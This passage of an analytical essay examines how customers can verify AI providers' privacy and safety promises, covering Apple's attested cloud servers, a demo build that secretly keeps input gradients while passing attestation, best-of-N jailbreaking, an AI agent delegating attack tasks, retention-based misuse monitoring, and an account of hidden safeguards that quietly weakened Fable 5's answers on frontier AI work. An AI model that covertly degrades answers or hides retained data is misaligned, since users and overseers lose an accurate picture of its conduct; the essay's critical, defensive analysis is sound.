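In PCC, the new code has a new measurement. If Apple installs the build without listing it, devices won't send it any requests. If Apple does list it, anyone watching the log can see the new build, and Apple can't remove the entry later without leaving evidence. Apple also promises to publish the build itself within 90 days of listing it or once relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. Researchers can then look for the code that copies prompts.

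Apple therefore can't deploy the change secretly, but it can deploy it before any outsider has read it. If Apple released a build every two weeks, devices could be using the seventh build before researchers could examine the first. Devices could be set to reject a build until Apple had published it, but this would also delay security fixes.

Settings need a separate check because they can change what a program does without changing its code. The same Grok Build program file, for example, uploaded whole projects one day and nothing the next. Apple's security guide describes properties and assets that can change while a server is running. A reviewer who has read the code knows what each setting can do, but still has to consider every value Apple could choose.

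### What the mechanism enforces

Hardware and cryptography enforce only part of each of Apple's promises to users:

| Promise | Enforced by hardware or cryptography | Depends on code or people |
|---|---|---|
| No storage after the request | A restart makes everything on the server's data volume unreadable | Deleting each request when it ends, and keeping prompts out of outgoing logs |
| No privileged staff access | Nobody can load unsigned code onto a running server | Whether the signed code contains a way in |
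| No targeting of one user | Access tokens don't identify the user, and only a few servers can decrypt each request | The company that hides users' internet addresses must not share them with Apple |

The server's security hardware replaces the data volume's encryption key at every restart and keeps no copy of the old one. Between restarts, the promise depends on software that deletes each request, so a faulty build could keep a week's prompts on a server that ran for a week. Researchers therefore need to read the deletion code and the code that controls what may leave the server. Apple has left out general-purpose logging and allows only predefined records to leave.

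Apple also left out the usual debugging tools, as well as remote shells, which let staff type commands into a server from elsewhere. PCC's staff must rely on a small set of approved measurements. Keeping the privacy promise therefore makes some faults harder to investigate, as Anthropic's access controls did in 2025.

To prevent targeting, Apple has to confirm that a device may use PCC without learning whose device it is. It uses blind signatures. The device creates a token m, multiplies it by a disguised random number r, and sends Apple

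m × r^e mod N,

where N and e form Apple's public key. Apple signs this with its secret exponent d:

(m × r^e)^d = m^d × r mod N.

The device divides by r, which leaves m^d, a valid signature on a token that Apple never saw. A relay run by another company also hides the device's IP address. An attacker who controlled one server would therefore get a small share of everyone's requests, but couldn't direct a particular person's requests to that server.

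All of this relies on the device carrying out the checks properly. Apple writes that software too, and the server log doesn't cover it.

### What outside researchers found

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) examined the device software on a Mac and an iPhone made for security research. They confirmed that both used the published protocol, then altered the access tokens to see which ones the servers would accept.

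A "one-time" token worked between two and five times. The servers also accepted tokens copied from another device, although Apple's documentation said they checked that the one-time and longer-lived tokens belonged together. When the researchers overwrote the longer-lived token's signature with zeros, the server still answered as long as the one-time token was valid. Apple's published source code contained a check for that signature, but it seemed to be inactive in production.

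None of these faults exposed a prompt. They affected who could use the service, and an attacker still needed a valid one-time token. The missing signature check is still a warning to anyone who relies on published source code. Apple publishes only part of the source, and outsiders can't build an identical program from it. To find out what the servers do, they have to analyse the compiled program, which is much slower than reading source code. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but left the protocol and the checks unchanged.

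Apple also gives researchers a version of the server software that they can run on a Mac. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code, and up to $50,000 for accidental disclosure through a deployment or configuration problem. The lowest maximum reward is for the kind of failure that an ordinary change is most likely to cause.

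Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one of the security company's researchers was awarded $150,000 for finding a path traversal flaw, in which a crafted file name makes a program reach outside its intended folder. Attestation does not protect against such a flaw in a listed build, because the device checks which build is running, not whether Apple's code has flaws.

Formal audits are less useful to the public. A SOC 3 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's internal controls, normally written for general readers. But a notice in the *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* forbids outside readers from disclosing any of its contents, so they can't use it as public evidence. Such audits also cover a past period, whereas a device checks the server each time it sends a request.

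### When a listed build breaks the promise

A build can pass every check and still store data it shouldn't. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) demonstrated this with a small imitation of PCC. The paper focuses on Apple Reference Image, a feature that certifies photographs as genuine and sends the camera's raw pixels to PCC for processing.

Husain and Nguyen wrote two server programs that each resized a photograph and returned it. The second also used the photograph for a step of AI training and secretly kept part of the result. They listed both programs in their test log. For all 27 photographs, both servers passed attestation and returned identical files. As a control, they removed the second program from the log, and the client then rejected it.

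The retained data was a gradient, the set of numbers that tells a training program how to adjust a model. For one neuron in the model's first layer, with weights W, bias b, input x and training error E,

∂E/∂W = (∂E/∂b) × x.

Dividing the first gradient by the second gives x, the photograph at the size the model received it. Husain and Nguyen recovered each 64-by-64-pixel image almost perfectly. The gradient took up about 48 KB, enough for three colour values per pixel at four bytes each. The server had in effect kept a copy of the small image. Keeping it added at most 2.1 milliseconds to the median response time, which a user would be unlikely to notice.

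The experiment shows more about attestation than about Apple, and Husain and Nguyen don't claim that Apple trains on these photographs. They approved both programs themselves, and nobody inspected either one before its release. In PCC, researchers could eventually read the build, and the stored gradient would have to leave the server through a restricted channel before the next restart.

They recommend turning off persistent storage and outgoing connections unless a task needs them, and having independent reviewers check the permissions. This would also make policy as code more useful. Engineers could put all storage decisions in one small component. They would then need both a proof that the component never keeps a ZDR prompt and attestation that the server is running it.

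Verifying a safety commitment also requires both attestation and review. Attestation could show that a build contains a blocking classifier, but the build might still skip it for traffic with an internal-use flag, as Anthropic's system did for its contractors. A reviewer would have to check every condition that lets a request skip the classifier.

### Whose hardware vouches for the server?

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the hardware key that signs it. *PCC* (2024), a commentary by the security company Trail of Bits, objected that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. The scheme protects users against a careless engineer or an intruder, but less well against Apple itself, because Apple both runs and certifies the servers.

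Physical attacks are another risk. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on protected areas of Intel and AMD server processors. They built a device for less than $1,000, placed it between a processor and its memory, and recorded the encrypted traffic. The processor encrypted the same data at the same address identically each time, and the repeated patterns let them work out secret keys, including attestation keys. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker could make an unprotected machine appear genuine. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope for these protections, but cloud customers need protection from anyone with access to the building.

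The attack became more relevant to Apple in June 2026. According to *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple has extended PCC to Google's data centres for its most demanding AI features, using Intel processors, NVIDIA chips and Google's Titan security chip. Wherever a compromised component could leak user data, Apple requires attestation from hardware made by at least two independent companies. It also keeps a ledger of the machines in its fleet that nobody can secretly alter.

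These measures make a stolen Intel key much less useful, because an attacker would also need to defeat another company's hardware and get the machine into the ledger. They also reduce users' dependence on Apple's own keys, but users now have to trust more companies and more software. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, warns that some risk remains for users even if the provider follows the agency's guidelines.

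The expansion was a large deployment change. Apple said its core requirements were exactly the same, but that the Google-hosted service would add protections over the summer until it had the complete set. During that period, a device could use attestation to check which approved software was running, but not whether all the promised protections were in place.

### Google, WhatsApp and the AI labs

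Google introduced its counterpart, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on protected hardware and uses attestation to check the servers. The security company NCC Group reviewed the system that year and found a timing weakness in the relay that hides users' IP addresses. Under certain conditions, the weakness could be used to identify someone. Google considered the risk low because many people use the system at once. NCC Group also found faults in the attestation software that an attacker could use to disrupt the service.

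In September 2026, Google announced that it would add lasting memory to Private AI Compute. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes a layer that protects users' data across their devices, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reports it as a plan. Memory makes the privacy promise harder to check. Any stored prompt is a breach if a service promises to store nothing, but if the service stores data by design, a reviewer has to establish who can decrypt each item, what the service may use it for, and whether deletion works. Apple's security guide now describes an agent that keeps limited information between requests, which raises a smaller version of the same problem.

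Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025, so that AI could summarise messages that Meta can't normally read. Like Apple's system, it uses attested servers, anonymous access tokens and an outside relay. Meta planned to record its software measurements in a ledger kept by a third party, which would make it harder to show different logs to different people.

AI labs are interested in the same methods. In 2025, Anthropic published early research on confidential inference, in which a model handles encrypted requests inside protected hardware, and OpenAI's Private Stack team is working on related protections. This work is needed even when customers hold their own encryption keys, because the model still has to read the prompt unencrypted. The labs also have reasons to look at prompts, such as searching weeks of traffic for signs of misuse. Apple either lacks these reasons or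 has chosen to give them up.

### Can reviewers keep up, and who pays?

Frequent releases reduce the value of a public log. An AI lab might change its server software several times a day, and outside reviewers can't analyse every build from scratch. They could examine only the differences between builds, but even this is slow without complete source code. The provider can help by keeping the components that handle storage and network connections small and separate, and changing them rarely. If the provider then changed the software to calculate answers faster, it would still need a new log entry, but reviewers could see that the storage component's measurement hadn't changed.

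This works only if the other components can't store or send anything. Otherwise, an engineer could break the promise in a part of the software that reviewers skipped.

Serving large models this way also costs more. Apple originally designed its own servers for PCC and now needs NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres for its most demanding features. Apple also uses computing time to recycle the software that handles requests, so that leftover data doesn't build up.

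Dittmar and colleagues found that PCC's model was less accurate than its leading rivals. On a widely used multiple-choice test, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led it by 16.7% to 22.8%, depending on the wording of the prompts. That gap is poor evidence about the cost of attestation, because Apple used its own model and may have chosen a smaller one. The measurements also ended in March 2026, before Apple introduced models built with Google's Gemini technology. The cost objection is stronger for labs that serve the largest models to businesses all day, although the June expansion shows that large models can run under these protections.

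### Testing the answers instead

Most business customers don't have a device that checks the provider's servers. They can still test whether the model behind an interface has changed, by comparing its answers with those of a reference model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a statistical problem. A customer sends the same prompts to the interface and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same model. Individual answers vary, so the test compares how often different answers occur. If k measures how similar two answers are, the squared distance between the reference model P and the interface Q is

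D² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are answers from P, y and y′ are answers from Q, and E is the average.

Suppose the reference model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, while the interface gives each answer half the time. Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two reference answers match 58% of the time, two interface answers match 50% of the time, and a reference answer matches an interface answer 50% of the time. The squared distance is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. If the models were identical, it would be zero apart from sampling error.

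With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test detected a median of 77.4% of cases across several kinds of alteration, including compressing the model to save money and fine-tuning it (training it further). In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had released.

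A difference doesn't prove that a provider broke a promise or made the model worse. The provider may have disclosed the change, or may use software that produces slightly different probabilities. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, one or two of 31 unchanged services would fail by chance, though chance can't explain 11 failures.

The method needs a trusted copy of the model, so it works best for models that anyone can download. Customers of Claude or GPT have no such copy, but they can compare today's answers with ones they collected earlier. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) describes a test of this kind that requests a single token and records the probabilities the interface returns for it. The test could detect a single step of further training at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but it works only if the interface returns those probabilities.

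Dittmar and colleagues used a simpler version on PCC. They repeated selected questions between December 2025 and early March 2026 and got the same results, so they concluded that Apple hadn't changed the model. This is reasonable evidence that Apple didn't replace the whole model, but a few repeated questions could miss a small adjustment. To ask thousands of questions, the researchers had to disable security features on a Mac and collect access tokens from several devices. Such tests should now be easier. *Foundation Models on Private Cloud Compute* (Crosley, 2026) describes a way for ordinary app developers to call the models.

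Changes that affect only some requests are much harder to detect. If a provider sends a share q of requests to a different model, the squared distance shrinks to q² times its full size, and the number of answers needed grows roughly as 1/q². The customer needs about 100 times as many answers if q is 10%, and more than 15,000 times as many if q is 0.8%, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic misrouted in early August 2025. The 15,000 figure assumes the misrouted requests are spread evenly. Anthropic's routing usually kept sending the same user to the same servers, so an affected customer could have detected the fault much sooner, while most other customers would have had no misrouted requests to detect.

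If storing a prompt doesn't affect a provider's answers, no number of answers will reveal that the provider stored it. Husain and Nguyen's two servers, for example, returned identical photographs although one kept a copy of the input.

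## The launch of Claude Fable 5: changes to retention and to answers

Customers mostly depend on a provider to tell them when it starts storing their prompts. Anthropic told its customers in June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable models. Using either model meant letting Anthropic keep prompts and answers for 30 days, even for customers accustomed to zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic was less open about the safeguards it gave Fable 5 at the same launch, which were meant to weaken the model's answers on frontier AI development. It did not tell users when those safeguards affected them.

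### Anthropic's case for keeping the text

Ordinary classifiers judge one request at a time, and some attacks become visible only across several. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps submitting slightly altered copies of the same prompt, perhaps hundreds of them, until one succeeds. If each copy has a 0.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

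1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 92%.

Other attackers may never send a request that looks dangerous. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could come from an ordinary security engineer.

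Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the problem of stolen credentials. If a thief uses a bank's account, the misuse may be detectable only by comparing it with the bank's usual traffic. Agents can also cause harm that can't be detected from any single request. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

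Not all of these examples require a provider to keep the text. Best-of-N attacks produce a series of blocked requests, and Anthropic already keeps classifier results for ZDR customers, so it could count the blocks. Houze's attacker might not trigger any classifier, and software could connect the two conversations only if it had a record of what the first was about. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says that in general a system cannot detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

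Anthropic promised at the launch not to train new Claude models on the retained data or use it for "any non-safety-related purpose", according to lebovic's forum discussion, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. That wording does not rule out training a safety classifier on customers' text. Customers also cannot easily check whether Anthropic keeps the promise, because a copy kept for safety looks the same as a copy kept for anything else.

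In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic called retention "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers" but essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests. The argument is sound but incomplete, because Anthropic's announcements don't include a count of attacks that only the retained text revealed. Customers would need that count to judge whether the benefit justified their loss of privacy.

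### What customers stood to lose

Many business customers have made their own promises to clients about data. If a law firm has told a client that no AI supplier will store the client's documents, it can't use Fable 5 on them under the 30-day rule, however well Anthropic protects the data. Lutkus (2026) warned people in law, healthcare and finance about the rule in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*.

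The customers who later worked with Anthropic on a replacement explained that when a company adds a supplier that holds sensitive data, it has to notify its own customers and update their contracts. Human review was another obstacle, because rules limit who may read privileged legal material, non-public financial information and drug-safety reports, and an approved reviewer at Anthropic is still an outsider.

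Some objections were unrelated to regulation. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models with private questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 rather than expose those questions. In lebovic's discussion, a user called pseudosavant objected that Anthropic had promised deletion after 30 days only "in almost all cases", and pointed out that a coding agent's traffic can add up to a whole codebase. As with ZDR, the exceptions are data that Anthropic's safety systems have flagged or that the law requires Anthropic to keep.

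Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* concluded that using one of these models voided a negotiated zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreement for that traffic, with no opt-out. That is right about the new models, but Anthropic did not start storing existing traffic. Customers could keep using older models under ZDR, and Anthropic rejects Fable 5 requests from workspaces without retention, with an error that explains why. Retention starts only after someone at the customer selects it and accepts the terms in a dialog box.

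This is a good way to implement a deliberate change in software, because a forgotten setting causes an error instead of storing a document. It has two weaknesses, though. The administrator who clicks "accept" may not know what the company's lawyers negotiated, and retention is set for the whole workspace rather than for each model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that ZDR is unavailable in any workspace where people can reach the new models, so a team that also uses an older model there loses ZDR for those requests too.

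Anthropic withdrew the new models on 12 June, three days after the rule took effect, and restored Fable 5 on 1 July, according to Lutkus. A customer that had switched a busy workspace to retention on launch day, and didn't switch it back, went nearly three weeks with neither ZDR nor access to Fable 5.

The longer-lasting problem is that the retention term applies to every model Anthropic designates a "Covered Model", which it does when it judges that a model's capabilities call for extra safeguards. It added Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to the list on 31 August and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A company that signed a ZDR agreement for Claude in 2025 still has that agreement, but it covers none of the models the company would now most want to use.

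### The September revision

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which moves the stored text to the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, including members of a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks. The group's president listed the questions they wanted settled: who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can see and when a person may look (Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*).

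EFS works as follows:

1. The system writes the customer's prompts and answers to storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's keys.
2. Automated software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials.
3. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains neither prompts nor answers.
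4. The customer's security team collects the case and investigates, using the text in its own storage.

Pogorelec reports that no one at Anthropic or the cloud companies can review the content, and that they do not train models or classifiers on it. The ban on training classifiers is stricter than Anthropic's June promise.

The Stack reported that customers still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor. That is closer to the truth than CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, which called the change a reversal. Customer pressure clearly contributed to the change, and competition probably did too, since OpenAI had promised two weeks earlier to keep offering zero data retention on its strongest models.

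EFS entered public beta in late November, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. It is available on Anthropic's platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, but not yet on Microsoft's. Only eligible organisations can join, and for everyone else, 30-day retention remains the default on every covered model.

In the meantime, Anthropic has let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successors under ordinary ZDR for their own internal applications. It describes this exemption as temporary and reserves the right to withdraw it. The exemption is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention is essential, because these customers have had no monitoring across requests. Anthropic may reasonably think that a vetted bank is unlikely to attack anyone, but someone who stole the bank's credentials would also avoid that monitoring. The classifiers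 that check each request still apply.

### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August. It addresses the same attacks, and its main version also keeps the text in the customer's storage. A phased rollout to API customers began on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a summary of OpenAI's implementation guide by the consultancy Convective.

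OpenAI's system writes a record only when a classifier refers an exchange or a sampling rule selects one. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and puts them in the customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage, where they expire after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record, but no copy. If the customer has turned on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record.

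When the software detects a risk, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that wants to appeal can share the text.

OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for September, and its documentation now refers customers to one. The documentation also describes two other arrangements that the August preview did not emphasize. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI stores the text itself, but staff cannot review it unless the law requires them to. Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, staff may read content that classifiers have flagged. OpenAI can move a ZDR customer to either arrangement for a particular model with advance written notice.

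| | Who stores the text? | Can the provider's staff read it? | What leaves the monitoring system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud provider | A few approved reviewers, for example after a flag | Flags to Anthropic |
| Anthropic's EFS | The customer | No | A Safety Case to the customer |
| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer | No | The full alert to the customer, category and severity to OpenAI |
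| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI | Only if the law requires it | Category and severity to OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged text | Yes, for flagged text | Flagged text to reviewers |

OpenAI's separate exception for images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material applies even under ZDR.

The two companies' positions are therefore closer than they looked in August. Both want to monitor across requests and now prefer to leave the text with the customer, and both can make retention a condition of using a model. Anthropic announced its requirement for everyone at once, while OpenAI kept the option to require retention from individual customers.

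According to Gogia, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. EFS moves Anthropic to OpenAI's position, which Gogia noted shifts the work of investigation to customers. A large bank has a security team for that, but a small medical-records company may have nobody who can tell a real attack from an engineer testing the company's own defences.

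Splitting the storage could also weaken detection. One of Anthropic's reasons for retention was to correlate activity across accounts. If an attacker uses credentials stolen from five companies, each company's storage will hold only part of the evidence, under a different key. Anthropic's announcement does not explain how its software would combine this evidence.

### What a customer can check

Customers can verify much more under these designs than when a provider keeps the text on its own servers. The records are in the customer's own account, so the customer can count them, confirm which key encrypts them and make sure they expire. The customer can also use its cloud logs to see each time the provider's software opens a record or uses the key.

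Customers can use the number of records to check whether monitoring is running. Under EFS, it should roughly match the number of requests. OpenAI stores only some exchanges, so the customer would need to know the sampling rate. For example, if OpenAI sampled 1% of 200,000 requests, the customer should find about 2,000 records, give or take 90, plus any that classifiers referred. Finding only 1,500 would suggest a fault.

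A customer can also withdraw the key on a test account, after which the provider should be unable to read the account's earlier records. If a later alert depends on something in those records, the provider must have kept the text or information derived from it.

The handling of text before it reaches the customer's storage is harder to verify. The monitoring software, like the model, has to read each prompt unencrypted. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copies "once the information has been transferred", which implies that they briefly hold one beforehand. A customer's key protects the stored record but not a second copy that a faulty logging tool made on the way. Attestation could give customers evidence about the software that handles the text at that stage, but Tetali lists appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems in such designs.

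What a customer can check also depends on who runs the detector. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, described EFS as monitoring by "automated systems we provide to you", but according to a Wells Fargo statement in Anthropic's announcement, Anthropic operates the detection. If the software ran inside the customer's network, the customer could record everything it sent out, as a researcher did with Grok Build. If it runs at the provider, the customer can see that the provider opened a record but not what the provider did next. Amazon and Google run the safeguards for some of their own customers, who therefore have to trust another company as well. When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* appeared, neither lab had published an independent audit of its design.

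### New parts that a change could break

Ordinary ZDR can be fairly simple, since the system answers the request and stores nothing. Both new designs add components, and a later deployment change could break a promise that depends on any of them.

**Writing the record.** A write to the customer's storage will eventually fail, perhaps because an administrator has changed a permission. The provider's software could then refuse the request, answer without monitoring, or hold the text in the provider's own storage until the connection recovers. Holding the text would break ZDR, but an engineer might well choose it because it keeps both the service and the monitoring running. The provider should decide in advance how the software will respond, and test that response by deliberately blocking a write.

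OpenAI requires customers not to delete records before the 30 days are up, so a customer can break the arrangement by changing its own systems. A company that automatically clears its storage every week would leave gaps in the monitor's records, and one whose expiry rule failed would accumulate sensitive text indefinitely.

An alert that contains only a category and a severity can't carry much of anyone's text. With 20 categories and five levels of severity, it has 100 possible values, which is less than seven bits, or about one letter. If an engineer later added a free-text summary to help with appeals, an alert could contain the whole prompt. A provider can prevent this by having the receiving system reject any alert that isn't one of the fixed values.

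To choose which rule applies to each request, Anthropic's gateway now has to check whether the model is covered, whether the workspace has retention, whether the customer has the temporary exemption and whether the customer has joined EFS. These four yes-or-no checks give 16 combinations. Anthropic also planned to make customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review separate options within EFS, which would add more. If Anthropic released a new covered model and forgot to add it to the gateway's list, the gateway might apply the rule for older models, and nobody would see an error.

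The last of these is a good candidate for policy as code, since a solver can check every combination. The other three need tests on the running system.

### Weaker answers that users couldn't see

Anthropic's other change at the launch affected requests for help with frontier AI development, meaning work on building the most capable models. Fable 5's system card described safeguards meant to make the model less helpful with such work, and users saw no sign when the safeguards were active. Anthropic reversed the decision within days, after criticism.

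One argument for hiding a safeguard like this is that people who are refused know they have reached a limit, and they can reword the request until it gets through, as in a best-of-N attack. Someone who gets a mediocre answer may just give up.

Hidden weakening misleads honest users too. An engineer at a small AI company might ask for a faster way to train a model, get code slightly worse than Fable 5 could have written, see no improvement in testing and abandon a good idea. A refusal would delay the engineer by a few minutes, since another tool or a colleague could help. Hidden weakening also makes ordinary faults harder to diagnose. Anthropic had spent part of that spring investigating complaints about Claude Code's quality, and had denied ever degrading its models on purpose. After Fable 5, a user who got a bad answer had reason to wonder whether it had been weakened deliberately.

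The system card did make the safeguard easier to find. If a hidden limit affects one request in 1,000 and cuts the success rate on those requests from 70% to 40%, the overall rate falls by only 0.03 percentage points. An engineer comparing two versions on separate tasks would need about 18 million tasks per version for a drop that small to reach statistical significance at the usual 95% level. An engineer who knew which subject the limit affected could test only that subject, where the drop is 30 points, with about 20 tasks per version.

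But ordinary users don't run such tests, and few read a system card before asking a question. Publishing a rule informs researchers and journalists, but most users still won't know when a particular answer is weaker. A provider could add a short notice to the answer, or a field in the API response, stating that a limit applied, without revealing what triggered it. Anthropic had already done something similar for retention, where a request that broke the new rule returned an error message identifying the problem.

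### When a court changes the terms

A court can force a provider to keep data longer than usual. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased themselves. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and API customers without ZDR. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, as well as ZDR customers, whose text OpenAI said it had never stored. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the data it had already set aside.

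A promise to delete text after 30 days proved much weaker than a promise not to store it. When the order arrived on 13 May, OpenAI might have had 30 days of an API customer's logs. By the time the duty to keep logs ended 136 days later, it could have had 166 days of them. The order also required a deployment change, because engineers had to stop deletion for some accounts and leave it running for others. A mistake would have broken either the court order or a promise to a customer.

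Anthropic's 30-day rule exposes its customers to the same risk, because a court can order a company to preserve whatever it holds. EFS and Private Safety Processing should reduce that risk, since the provider has no lasting copy and may not have the key, but they do not remove it. Opponents in a lawsuit could demand the logs from the customer, who previously had none, and OpenAI's index would help show that the logs exist. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, neither company has addressed whether a court could order a customer to hand over its logs in a suit against the AI provider.

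### What fair notice requires

The purpose of notice is to let customers act before a change affects their data. How long they need depends on what they have to do:

notice needed = time to find affected uses + time to notify clients + time to move the work

A law firm might take two weeks to find every tool that uses the model, then have to give its clients 30 days' notice, then spend three weeks moving to another supplier. That comes to 65 days. OpenAI's documentation sets no minimum period for its written notice, so the firm can't tell whether it would have enough time.

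Anthropic's approach largely avoids the problem at launch, because nothing changes until the customer chooses a new model. Customers will face pressure to switch later, when the older models fall behind or Anthropic retires them. Fair notice to customers who can't accept retention therefore includes a date until which they can rely on a model that doesn't require it. The temporary ZDR arrangement needs such a date too. A hospital that builds a system on Fable 5.2 under that arrangement has a poor basis for promises to patients, because Anthropic could withdraw the arrangement at any time, with no stated notice period.

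Notice of a change should reach the person who negotiated ZDR as well as the developer who sees the dialog box. It should also reach companies that use Claude through a software supplier. If the supplier turns on retention in its own workspace, its customers' text is stored, but those customers never see Anthropic's error message or accept its terms.

The text of the notice has to stay available and consistent. At the launch, Amazon told customers that data would leave its "data and security boundary" once they opted in to retention, according to a passage quoted on Hacker News. By July, Anthropic was telling customers that data retained through Amazon Bedrock stayed in AWS. A customer comparing the two can't tell whether the arrangement changed or one company described it wrongly. Anthropic's July page also directed readers to a technical white paper on the risks and privacy controls, but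 the October version no longer mentions it. Dated versions of the notice, with a list of changes, would let a customer show an auditor which terms it had accepted.

A court order may leave no time for advance notice, but the provider can still promptly tell customers which accounts the order covers and exempts, and when the duty ends. When a provider chooses to make a change, the law may limit how and when it can alter its terms, and some government customers have specific rights to notice.

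## Change notices, audits and contract duties: FedRAMP and other rules

FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal use, gives federal agencies unusually detailed rights to know when a cloud service changes. Its *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out providers' duties. The rules apply to every kind of cloud service, but several of their examples involve AI.

### Notice instead of permission

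FedRAMP announced in *Delivering Significant Change* (February 2026) that providers no longer needed the government's permission for significant changes and could give notice instead. It said the permission requirement was a major reason companies built separate government versions of their products, and it wanted agencies to get new capabilities sooner.

The current rules came out in June. Certified providers must follow them from 1 January 2027, though those certified under the older of FedRAMP's two systems have a grace period until 1 June. The rules run until the end of 2028, and a provider that doesn't adopt them will lose its certification (FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*).

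A change is significant if it is "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system", a definition quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The provider decides which type of change it is making, and the type determines the notice:

| Type of change | Example | Notice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary code fixes, new firewall rules | None |
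| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Starting to train on agencies' data | 30 and 10 business days before starting, then within 5 after finishing and 5 after verifying |
| Certification class change | Moving the whole service to another level of assurance | The service needs a new assessment |

Providers send notices to FedRAMP and every agency that uses the service. Each notice must include the reason for the change, its effect on customers, a plan for verifying the affected security controls, a copy of the impact analysis and the name of the person who approved the change. Providers must publish each notice in a machine-readable format and keep the past year's notices available. Before a transformative change, FedRAMP recommends but does not require that an outside assessor review any security decision that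 needs human judgement.

In an emergency, a provider can make a change before sending the notices. It must also keep a record of how it classified each change, and FedRAMP can ask to see that record.

### Classifying three changes to an AI service

**A new model version** is usually adaptive, as long as it doesn't expose agencies' data to a new service. Agencies are therefore notified afterwards, and the deadline for notice runs from the end of the rollout. If a staged rollout takes three weeks, an agency in the first group could use the new model for five weeks before its notice arrives. The change becomes transformative if it affects agencies' data in a new way. A model that came with a new retention rule, as Claude Fable 5 did, would probably be transformative.

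**A new logging path** could be a routine, adaptive or transformative change, none of which requires a new assessment. FedRAMP's definition of federal customer data covers what an agency's users supply but excludes telemetry and other metadata that the provider generates, so a log of response times is routine. A log that copies prompts to another store inside the approved system is probably adaptive, and one that sends most prompts to a new outside company is probably transformative.

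An engineer who accidentally logs prompts usually believes the log contains only metadata. The engineer therefore classifies the change as routine, the provider sends no notice, and FedRAMP would find a plausible explanation in the records. FedRAMP's definition also leaves some doubt about whether it covers the model's answers, because the agency doesn't supply them, even though a summary of a confidential document may reveal most of its important content. FedRAMP warns that individual contracts may protect more than its definition does.

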